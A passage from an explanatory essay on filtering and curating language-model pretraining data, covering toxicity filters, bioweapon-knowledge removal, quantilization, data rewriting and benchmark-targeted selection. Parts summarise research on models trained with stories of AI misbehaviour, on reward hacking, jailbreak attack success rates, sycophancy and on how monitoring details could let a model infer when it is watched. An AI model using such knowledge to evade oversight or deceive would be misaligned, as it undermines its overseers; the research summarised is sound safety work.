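| 10 | 95% | 5% | 0.01% | 2.95 | 0.05 |

The variance rises at first because confident answers start out rare. Plain answers also become more common for two rounds and then decline, so a developer who stopped after the second round might think that repeated selection favors plain answers. By the tenth round, hesitant answers have almost disappeared, although people would still choose one over a confident answer a quarter of the time.

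The confident share grows more slowly when people have fewer answers to choose from. With only two, it rises from 10% to 13.6% in the first round instead of to 20%.

Ferbach and colleagues also show that this process can match reinforcement learning, even though the developer never calculates a reward. When people choose from very many outputs, *t* rounds of retraining have the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1/*t* for moving away from the original model, so more rounds act like a weaker penalty.

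The tenth model in the table may be more accurate than the first if confident answers are usually right. But if confidence hides mistakes, as it did for the crowdworkers described earlier, the model may get worse while average appeal rises in every round. In either case, filtering removes hesitant answers, including those where hesitation was appropriate.

### What mixing in real data changes

If some original data goes into every round, the developer keeps all three kinds of answer and still gains some approval. Suppose half of the training data always comes from the original mix in the table and the other half from answers people have just chosen. After ten rounds, the shares are about 26% confident, 33% plain and 41% hesitant, and they barely change after that. Average appeal settles at about 1.85, compared with 1.50 at the start and a maximum of 3.

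No kind can disappear in this set-up, because the original half of the data guarantees each kind at least half of its original share. Ferbach and colleagues prove that average appeal stays above its starting level whenever outputs differ in appeal. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the original data, provided that the chosen outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training set, which is a quarter when there are four options, as on Midjourney. In the example, chosen outputs make up half of the training set and the model still settles down, so the condition is stricter than necessary, at least in this case.

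The researchers tested these predictions on small images from ten categories, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and retrained the model. When the reward was based on a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, airplanes took over within ten rounds. When it was based on how confidently the classifier recognised an image as any of the ten categories, the mix still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the categories stayed in roughly equal proportions while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

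Real data offers less protection if somebody chooses outputs maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports similar experiments in which some choices were designed to steer the model away from what people prefer. Adding real images brought the output closer to the real data, but a limited number was not enough to defend against the attack.

People's preferences may also change as they get used to a model's output, a possibility the theorem leaves out by holding appeal constant. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies what happens when preferences and the model influence each other. The process can then settle in a different place, and the paper warns of drifting preferences and a collapse in variety. It therefore proposes steering the process through the choice of real data, and gives a method for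 deciding which data to add and how much.

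## What is lost when offensive or dangerous text is removed?

People may disapprove of a page because of what it says, even if it is accurate and well written. A developer who deletes such pages may want a model that doesn't produce offensive or dangerous text, or one that lacks the information in those pages. These aims are easy to confuse, but deleting the pages can achieve the second without achieving the first.

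A model that has never read an insult can still combine ordinary words into one, because insults require no special knowledge, and it may be worse at detecting that it has done so. By contrast, a model can't easily infer from ordinary text how to make a virus more contagious. If only a small part of the web describes the methods, deleting that part may prevent the model from learning them.

### Word lists and toxicity scores

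The simplest filter of this kind is a blocklist, a list of forbidden words. C4, the cleaned set of English web pages mentioned earlier, excludes every page that contained any word from such a list. The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting those words.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports sizes for C4 with and without the blocklist, which imply that the blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. Long pages have more chances to contain a forbidden word, so the average deleted page was more than three times as long as the average page that survived. When the researchers sorted 100,000 deleted pages into groups by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

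They also estimated each page's dialect and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are uncertain, but the gap is very large. African American English was also scarce to begin with, and the figures imply that its share of pages fell from about 0.11% to 0.07% after the blocklist was applied.

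A toxicity classifier can assess a whole passage instead of single words. The best known, Perspective API, estimates how likely a comment is to be seen as so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make people leave the discussion. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) used these scores to filter C4 at three strengths and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version. Each model then wrote 25 continuations for each of a set of sentence openings. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, according to the same classifier.

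| Highest score allowed | Share of C4 kept | After a toxic beginning | After a harmless beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Filtering made the models less toxic, and human raters agreed. But removing the first 15% of documents lowered the rate of toxic output after toxic prompts by 24 points, while removing another 63% lowered it by only 22 more. Just 0.6% of C4's documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher, so nearly everything the strictest filter removed was text the classifier had scored as more likely harmless than toxic.

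Checking the model's output worked better than the strictest training filter. Welbl and colleagues had the model trained on all of C4 generate each continuation up to four times and used a second classifier to pick an acceptable one, which lowered the rates to 31% and 5%.

The filtered models also became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong measures against toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that the classifier still gave. We saw a similar effect with noisy quality scores, which become less reliable among the items that survive selection.

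*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two causes of the bias. Raters who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. And because many toxic comments attack minorities, a classifier can learn to treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of toxicity.

Xu and colleagues studied corrections that developers apply after pretraining, but these depend on the same kind of labels. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. When they strengthened the correction in another method, perplexity on African American English rose from about three times the level for white-aligned English to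 almost 400 times.

Better labels would reduce this bias, but they wouldn't remove the trade-off that Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. Filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce toxicity but also worse at identifying it. Later training reduced such effects of the pretraining data but didn't eliminate them. A developer who wants a model to moderate a forum, or to check its own answers, may therefore need some of the text that a toxicity filter removes.

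### Adding offensive text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took this idea further by training models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussions. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, in steps of 5 percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so the total rose from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens.

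The researchers expected the 4chan posts to give the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space these numbers describe. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

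max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*_*i* · *v*_*j*|,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units along the medical direction, which may damage its answers about medicine.

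In a tiny artificial model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, rare features were more entangled than common ones. As the researchers added data containing the rare features, the entanglement of those features fell towards that of the common ones, about 0.8.

The evidence from the language models is less direct, because it shows how easily toxicity can be detected inside a model, and a concept that is easy to detect can still overlap with others. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head, one of the small components that pass information between words. The probes were about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, and more of them were highly accurate.

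The researchers then tried several ways to make the finished models less toxic. They instructed the models to be respectful, trained them on example answers, or trained them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They also tried steering, which shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table shows toxicity on one of their two tests, on a scale from 0 to 100, and loss on ordinary web text.

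| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preferred answers | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

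Without any correction, the model trained on 4chan was much more toxic. With every correction, it was less toxic than the other model.

Part of the 4chan model's advantage under steering came with a larger increase in loss at the medium and strong settings. It is fairer to compare settings that give similar toxicity. Weak steering of the 4chan model and medium steering of the other both brought toxicity to about 20, but the 4chan model had the lower loss, 2.65 against 2.72. Its advantage on this test is therefore real, but smaller than it appears from the results for medium and strong steering.

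With steering, the model was least toxic when 4chan text made up 10% of its training data. Larger shares made the steered model more toxic, though still less toxic than one trained without any. General knowledge hardly changed. With the total amount of training held equal, accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, was 31.2% without 4chan text and at most 1.6 points higher with it.

The 4chan text may also make a corrected model harder to attack. Li and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that would make the models give harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time on the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% of the time on the model trained with it. They tried only 200 prompts, so the gap could be due to chance.

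Li and colleagues call their result a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter out toxic text. That claim is too strong, because they trained only a very small model, twice for each data mix. They also measured toxicity with Perspective API, and Welbl's raters often disagreed when it gave high scores to text from corrected models. The benefit also depends on steering, so anyone who can download the model and remove the steering gets a model that is more toxic than one trained without 4chan.

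### Keeping a model ignorant

Filtering has worked better when the aim is to keep a model from learning particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. They used a public test of related but harmless knowledge as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge.

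Their filter began with a blocklist of about 6,000 technical terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of the work. Unlike C4's blocklist, it flagged a document only if at least two listed terms appeared. The strict version deleted every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final stage and cleared almost half of them. The strict filter therefore probably deleted a lot of harmless science, and the researchers say they chose to delete too much rather than too little.

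Even so, they found no noticeable loss of ability outside biology in tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects. On the dangerous topics, the filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers.

O'Brien and colleagues had to correct the test because always picking the longest answer gave 46% accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for guessing. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Otherwise, a filter might have removed the knowledge being tested while the score stayed high.

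The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier protections, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on harmless Wikipedia text undid one of them but didn't bring back the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models.

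This seems to conflict with the 4chan results, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. Knowledge of a technical subject is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. Toxicity and a willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies, which a model can pick up without any precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another group's models, trained on data with harmful text in general filtered out, and these didn't consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones.

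The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier findings on coverage. Gao's quality filter made models worse at biomedical questions because it happened to remove biomedical text. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed a subject to produce the same kind of loss.

Filtering a model's training data gives little protection if someone later supplies the missing facts. When the researchers gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. Combining the filter with another protection helped against supplied passages, but no combination withstood both a supplied passage and further training.

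Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a wider range of weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models from scratch. They replaced the removed text with examples from a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples.

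Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, computer code, or harmless chemistry and biology. Mathematics results varied with the threshold, but in no clear direction. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points better than guessing, so we can't tell from this experiment how much knowledge a filter would remove from a much stronger model. They also didn't test whether further training could restore the lost knowledge.

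Chen and colleagues' choice of classifier is a small example of a proxy failing. They compared several classifiers on artificial documents written by language models. A large model following written instructions scored best, at 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller model trained on examples came second, at 0.94. The large model took too much compute to run on everything, so they tried using it to double-check what the small one flagged. Filtering with both slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions, while filtering with the small classifier alone lowered it. They think real web pages may differ too much from the artificial documents.

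A more precise filter could keep more of the useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents reduces unwanted abilities equally well while harming wanted ones less.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies already do this. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its openly released model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, says big companies reveal very little about such work.

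### Filtering the same data again

In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Robin Young of the University of Cambridge proposes filtering training data in repeated rounds. A developer trains a model on a collection of documents, uses it to score each one against written principles, deletes those that fail, and trains a new model on the rest. The developer repeats this until every remaining document passes the newest model's scoring.

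The process must stop eventually, because each round only removes documents and there are finitely many of them. But stopping doesn't guarantee a good result, since a process that deleted everything would also stop.

Young then argues that harmful text shrinks exponentially. If each round removes a fraction *p* of what remains, the share left after *n* rounds is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 50%, five rounds leave about 3%. The formula holds only if each new model catches harmful documents that the previous ones missed. Young says the filter's quality only has to stay constant, but a filter that makes the same judgement every time removes nothing in its second round, because everything left has already passed. Young concedes that later rounds may face subtler cases and remove less.

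The formula also leaves out harmless documents deleted by mistake. Suppose a pool of a million pages contains 10,000 harmful ones, and each round of filtering removes half of the remaining harmful pages and 5% of the remaining harmless ones. The first round deletes 5,000 harmful pages and 49,500 harmless ones. The fifth deletes about 310 harmful pages and 40,300 harmless ones, so only about one deletion in 130 removes a harmful page. By then, the filter has deleted 23% of the harmless pages.

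Young does offer a limit on how much useful text the process can lose. It says that the share of useful documents kept is at least

1 − *S* × (number both useful and harmful / number useful),

where *S* is the share of harmful documents removed. This limit doesn't hold in general. Take 1,000 useful documents and 100 harmful ones, with 20 documents belonging to both groups. If the filter removes exactly those 20, then *S* is 20% and the formula promises that at least 99.6% of the useful documents survive. Only 98% do. The proof assumes that the deleted documents are a typical mix of the harmful ones, but a filter may concentrate on those that are also useful. Deleting harmless documents by mistake can break the limit by much more.

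The most doubtful assumption is that a model trained on cleaner text will judge at least as well as one trained on unfiltered text. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering weakened models' ability to identify toxicity, and Li and colleagues found that their models identified it better the more 4chan text they were trained on. Young replies that obviously harmful text will stand out to a model trained only on clean text. But a dialect that makes up 0.07% of the data will stand out too, so a filter that relies on unfamiliarity could repeat the blocklists' mistakes.

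Young acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposal, but points out that people can read a sample of the final documents to check whether they are acceptable, which is much easier than inspecting the inside of a model. They would also need to read a sample of the deleted documents to find what the filter wrongly removed. A developer could avoid the problem of inexperienced judges by using the same outside classifier throughout, but then there would be little reason to repeat the filtering.

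### Stories about AI systems that misbehave

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to safety research. A model might learn from it how an AI system is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most writing about AI removed, which meant discarding 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of training. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

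The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations, each with one good and one bad option, and asked what an AI assistant would do. They based some questions on articles and others on textbooks. The artificial documents described situations like those in the article questions, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook questions.

| Training text | Bad option chosen, article questions | Bad option chosen, textbook questions |
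|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text helped, so filtering can sometimes change how a model tends to behave as well as limit what it knows. But adding good examples helped far more, including on the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Choosing at random would produce the bad option 50% of the time, so a rate of 51% doesn't establish a preference for misbehaviour, and adding bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions.

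Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training on instructions and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose the bad option on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers note that this resembles the 4chan result, where exposure to bad text made later correction easier. The timing seems to matter, since some models that read such stories only near the end of pretraining stayed worse after the further training.

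Models trained with good examples scored lower on seven tests of general ability. Their average accuracy was 45% to 47%, compared with 48% for the filtered model and 49% for the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't say how much of the difference is due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world, which models of this size can't do well enough to test.

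Tice and colleagues think the good examples worked better because many of them describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in such situations. They still see a use for filtering out some technical material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. Deletion has worked best for removing knowledge, such as these technical details.

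The team doesn't expect to recommend removing writing about AI in general. In an online discussion, one of the researchers said the main reason is that a model trained without this writing would probably understand AI much less well. It would then be less useful for AI safety research and worse at explaining the risks to policymakers and the public.

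## How can data be curated without losing the signal?

Deleting data works when a developer wants a model to be ignorant of something, but making a model good at many things requires using quality scores without losing useful text that scores too low. There are several ways to do this, from selecting less strictly to deleting nothing, but each still relies on a proxy.

### Sampling from the top fraction

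Suppose a developer needs 10 million pages from a pool of a billion. They could take the top 1% by score, or draw a tenth of the top 10% at random. The random draw has a lower average score, but it gives a stronger guarantee against harm the score doesn't detect.

The idea comes from research on AI agents. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent called a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as the things a person would be likely to do, by score. It then picks one at random from the top fraction *q* instead of choosing the action with the highest score.

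For training data, the base distribution is the pool. Let *D*(*x*) be the probability of drawing page *x* from the pool, and *Q*(*x*) the probability of drawing it from the top fraction. A page in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely, and every other page gets a probability of 0, so

*Q*(*x*) ≤ *D*(*x*)/*q*.

Now let *h*(*x*) be the harm that page *x* does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*x*) and adding up over all pages gives

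average harm in the selection ≤ (1/*q*) × average harm in the pool.

When *q* is 10%, the selected pages are on average at most 10 times as harmful as pages in the whole pool, and when *q* is 1%, they are at most 100 times as harmful. If one page in a thousand teaches a serious error, such pages make up at most 1% of the top 10% and at most 10% of the top 1%. These worst cases occur when every bad page scores high enough to be selected.

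The bound holds no matter how heavy-tailed the errors are or how they depend on quality. It also applies to an ordinary filter that keeps everything in the top 10%. Best-of-n selection has a similar limit, since choosing the best of 16 answers can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely.

The drawback is a lower average score. In the earlier example with normal errors and a correlation of 0.6, sampling from the top 10% instead of taking the top 1% reduces mean quality from 1.60 to 1.05 standard deviations. The limits on harm also multiply if a developer filters repeatedly, so two rounds that each keep 10% allow up to 100 times the original harm.

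The guarantee is useful only if the pool is already fairly harmless. The essay *when to use quantilization* defends a similar assumption about human teachers, who may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Raw web text has no such teacher, and if half the pool is harmful, a limit of 10 times that amount rules out nothing. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking, adds that it is hard to choose the right fraction and base distribution.

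Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea using what was in effect a data filter. Carey collected recordings of people playing three simple games, kept those with the highest proxy scores, and trained a program to imitate them. In one game, the true score depended on how far a hopping robot travelled and how long it stayed up, while the proxy was how far it leaned forward, and a program that directly maximised the lean made the robot fall over.

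Imitating the filtered recordings beat direct maximisation in all three games, but imitating all the recordings was often just as good. Filtering clearly helped only in the hopping game, when Carey kept the top 1%, and it gave somewhat worse results in the other two, including the only one with a theoretical guarantee.

The bound doesn't protect coverage either. It limits how much more common a page can become, but not how much rarer. If the Basque grammar from our earlier example scores in the bottom half of the pool, a random draw from the top 10% will never include it. We can't fix this by counting the loss as harm, because *h*(*x*) measures the effect of a page that is in the dataset, and this loss comes from a page that isn't. GPT-3's random threshold did give low-scoring pages a very small chance of being included.

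### Quotas for each domain

A developer can protect coverage directly by ranking pages only against others in the same domain. In the earlier pool of a million pages, half encyclopedia articles and half forum answers, a threshold of 2 kept about 11,400 articles and 675 answers. Keeping the top 1.2% of each half gives the same total, but with about 6,000 pages of each kind. The threshold is then about 2.25 for articles and 1.25 for answers, which cancels the one-point advantage the classifier gives encyclopedic prose.

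If the quotas match each domain's share of the pool, the quantilizer bound still holds, because no page becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the pool. The developer can therefore have both protections. However, quotas lower the average score, and they also lower quality when they keep pages from a domain that deserved its low scores, such as one that consists mostly of advertisements.

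*Organize the Web* (2025) offers a tool that sorts web pages by topic and format. The researchers used it to label a collection of 200 billion tokens and found that changing the groups' shares of the data improved test results. Topic and format quotas worked together, and combining quotas with a quality filter brought the benefits of both.

Quotas replace one proxy with three: the domain labels, the share assigned to each domain, and the score used within it. They protect only the differences that the labels capture. If forum answers in a minority dialect score lower than other forum answers, filtering will still remove them, even with a quota for forums. *Organize the Web* suggests finer categories as future work, such as dividing science and technology into separate disciplines, but very small categories are harder to label accurately and may contain few good pages.

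### Marking text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep every page and attach the filter's verdict to it. As the mislabelled photographs showed, this loses no information.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) tested conditional training, which labels undesirable text instead of removing it. The researchers scored each sentence or line of the training text, then put a "good" marker before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned from all of it. To generate text, the researchers started with the good marker. For toxicity and private information, they also prevented the model from writing either marker.

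A stricter threshold makes a filter delete more text, but with this method it only changes some markers from good to bad. The method did reduce the model's ability, and the researchers suspect this is because ordinary text has no markers. Leaving some training sentences unmarked probably reduces the problem. Introducing the markers only after pretraining noticeably reduced both ability and good behaviour over the first 100 million tokens.

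Marking doesn't remove the bias in the score. If a model learned perfectly, its output after the good marker would follow the same distribution as text that passed the filter. A classifier that wrongly scores a dialect as rude would therefore still keep that dialect out of the model's answers, although the model would have learned to read it. A small model also uses some of its limited capacity and training time on the bad text.

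Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a similar marker for harmful passages while training a model with 1.7 billion parameters. When the model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and favors those least likely to be followed by the marker. What the model learned from harmful text therefore helps it avoid writing any. Maini and colleagues found that when a model learned the marker only in later training, further training on harmless examples removed this protection.

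To decide what to mark, they scored each page for harm with two classifiers and used the higher score. This catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. If each classifier independently flags 5% of harmless pages by mistake, together they flag almost 10%. Such mistakes matter much less when the developer marks or rewrites the flagged pages instead of deleting them.

### Rewriting weak or harmful pages

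Maini and colleagues also had a language model rewrite harmful pages with explanations and context, producing about 100 billion tokens in 12 formats that ranged from podcasts to classroom lectures. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those conversations into educational articles.

Filtering, rewriting, examples of refusal and markers together reduced the success rate of attacks on the model from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard tests of ability but some increase in refusals of harmless requests. Because the result combines all four measures, it doesn't show how much rewriting contributed.

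One of their examples shows what rewriting can lose. The original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. Its opening explains why the picture is upsetting but leaves out the place, the year, and the fact that people bought these cards as souvenirs. The method therefore depends on the rewriting model to pick out what matters in a page, and the model can also add new facts or mistakes.

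Developers also rewrite ordinary web text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how Nemotron-CC's developers sorted web pages into quality levels to build a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens. They had a model rewrite pages from the lowest level once and pages from the highest level in five styles. Rewritten text makes up 1.9 trillion of the tokens. Rewriting made the lowest-level pages more usable, but it also gave the highest-level pages more weight in the dataset.

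In that study, models with 7 billion parameters averaged 64.9 on ten tests after training on Nemotron-CC, compared with 63.3 for a version of RefinedWeb. Neither dataset was filtered further. The two datasets also differ in how their makers cleaned them and removed duplicates, so rewriting may account for only part of the gap. Rewriting also makes leaked test questions harder to find, because developers usually search for matching runs of words and a paraphrased question won't match.

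Adding a small amount of new text, as Tice and colleagues did with their stories of well-behaved AI systems, costs much less than running a language model over trillions of tokens. They point out that a developer can add such text without filtering the rest of the data or changing the training method.

### Learning which pages help

All these methods need somebody to decide what makes a page good. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar et al., 2025) instead trains a small model to score each page by how much it helps another model learn.

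The scoring model gives page *x* a score φ(*x*), and the page's weight within a batch of training data is

*e*^φ(*x*) / total of *e*^φ over the batch.

For example, in a batch of two pages with scores of 1 and 0, the first gets 73% of the weight. The second model takes two training steps on the weighted data, and the researchers measure its loss on text it hasn't seen. They calculate how a small change in each of the scoring model's parameters would have changed that loss, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss. After many repetitions, pages that speed up learning receive high scores. Using more than two training steps per repetition made little difference.

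Calian and colleagues filtered each dataset by dropping the lowest-scoring pages. The best share to drop was 10% for C4, which its makers had already cleaned; 50% for a less cleaned version of C4; and 75% for the Pile, a varied collection with little filtering. In the best case, a billion-parameter model trained on filtered data matched one trained on unfiltered data with 46.6% less computing power. Filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons across datasets, model sizes and measures. The gains on C4 were small, and some test results got worse.

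Training the scoring model took about 58% as much computing power as training a billion-parameter model. At the highest rate of saving, the computing power saved makes up for this by the second model trained.

The proxy here is average loss on more text from the same dataset, so rare kinds of text have little influence on it. The Pile is over 97% English. Suppose a page lowers the loss on the other 3% by 0.3 and raises the loss on English by 0.01. The average loss rises by 0.0007, so the page counts as harmful. The low-rated pages in the Pile included tables and text in other languages, along with garbled characters and badly scanned documents. Changing the held-out text would change which pages rate highly, but somebody would have to choose that text.

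### Predicting what preference data will teach

When curating preference data, it may be most useful to ask what a model will learn from the raters' choices, including things the raters didn't intend. *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method intended to predict this before training. The paper is from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models and sells a product based on this research.

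The method passes each pair of answers through a model whose internal concepts the researchers have already identified. If a concept is more active in the preferred answers, training should strengthen it. Goodfire reports that these predictions match what models learn with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect.

Most of the tests used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. Training on it improved general performance but made models more likely to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced this to examples that presented the request as fiction, where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Correcting for these examples kept the performance gain and avoided the loss of safety.

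The method also found problems it couldn't fully fix. After training, models gave many more links on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of the links were made up. Models also began to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. A developer who looked only at the average sycophancy score would have missed this change, because that score hardly moved.

To test the method, the researchers added goblins to some of the preferred answers, which led a model to mention goblins in about half of its responses. They then used the method to find the cause and remove the habit. But frequent mentions of goblins are easier to notice than a slight preference for confident answers. The method can also detect only concepts that the researchers can identify inside the model, and someone still has to decide which of the predicted changes are bad.

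### When the benchmark becomes the proxy

Developers usually compare filters by benchmark scores, so they could save a step by selecting pages that resemble the benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tested this with a method called BETR. For each of more than 14,000 benchmark questions, BETR ranks a sample of 10 million web pages by how similar they are in meaning to the question. It scores each page based on its best rank for any question, then trains a simple classifier to predict which pages score well. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, not their test sets.

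On the chosen benchmarks, across the two pools, the method matched the results of other strong filters with only 35–55% of the computing power. The table shows the results of selecting pages for one benchmark at a time. HellaSwag tests common sense, MMLU tests exam subjects, and TriviaQA tests trivia.

| Benchmark targeted | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
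| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The model trained for HellaSwag scored barely above guessing on MMLU. Unfiltered data averaged 56.0 in the study, so five of the ten single-benchmark filters did worse overall than no filter.

Targeting all ten benchmarks avoided most of these losses, but only on those ten. In a longer training run, the targeted model averaged 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for a model that used the DCLM-Baseline filter. On 39 other benchmarks, the targeted model did worse, scoring 44.2 against 46.3. The researchers describe this as an example of Goodhart's law. The ten tests were varied and had seemed a fair measure of general ability, but they became a less reliable one once the filter selected for them.

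Targeting a wider variety of benchmarks helped. When the researchers targeted the 39 benchmarks instead, the model scored 46.4 on those and 65.0 on the original ten, slightly better than DCLM-Baseline on both. Results on unrelated tests were no better with five target benchmarks than with one, but they improved as the number rose from five towards 39.

This filter and DCLM-Baseline gave nearly identical results, yet only 32% of the pages they ranked in the top tenth were the same. That fits Xie's argument in *What is data quality?* that quality is a property of the process that generates a dataset, not of single pages.

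### Checking what the filter rejected

The simplest check is to train small models on equal amounts of rejected, kept and unfiltered text, then compare them on each kind of task. The FineWeb developers found this way that their duplicate removal was keeping the worse part of an old crawl. An overall average can hide the damage when a filter improves most results but discards nearly everything useful for one subject.

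If the filter keeps only 10% of the pool, a random sample of the pool is about 90% rejected text, so a model trained on rejected text will be much like one trained on unfiltered text. The developer then learns more by sampling pages from just below the threshold, which shows whether to loosen it, and by sampling each domain separately.

Reading rejected pages takes less work but is less sensitive. If a developer reads 300 at random and finds none worth keeping, the share of good pages is probably below 1%, but a billion rejected pages could still include nearly 10 million good ones. Readers' judgements of quality are also only a proxy for a page's value in training, and Li and colleagues found that such judgements had limited value for choosing training data.

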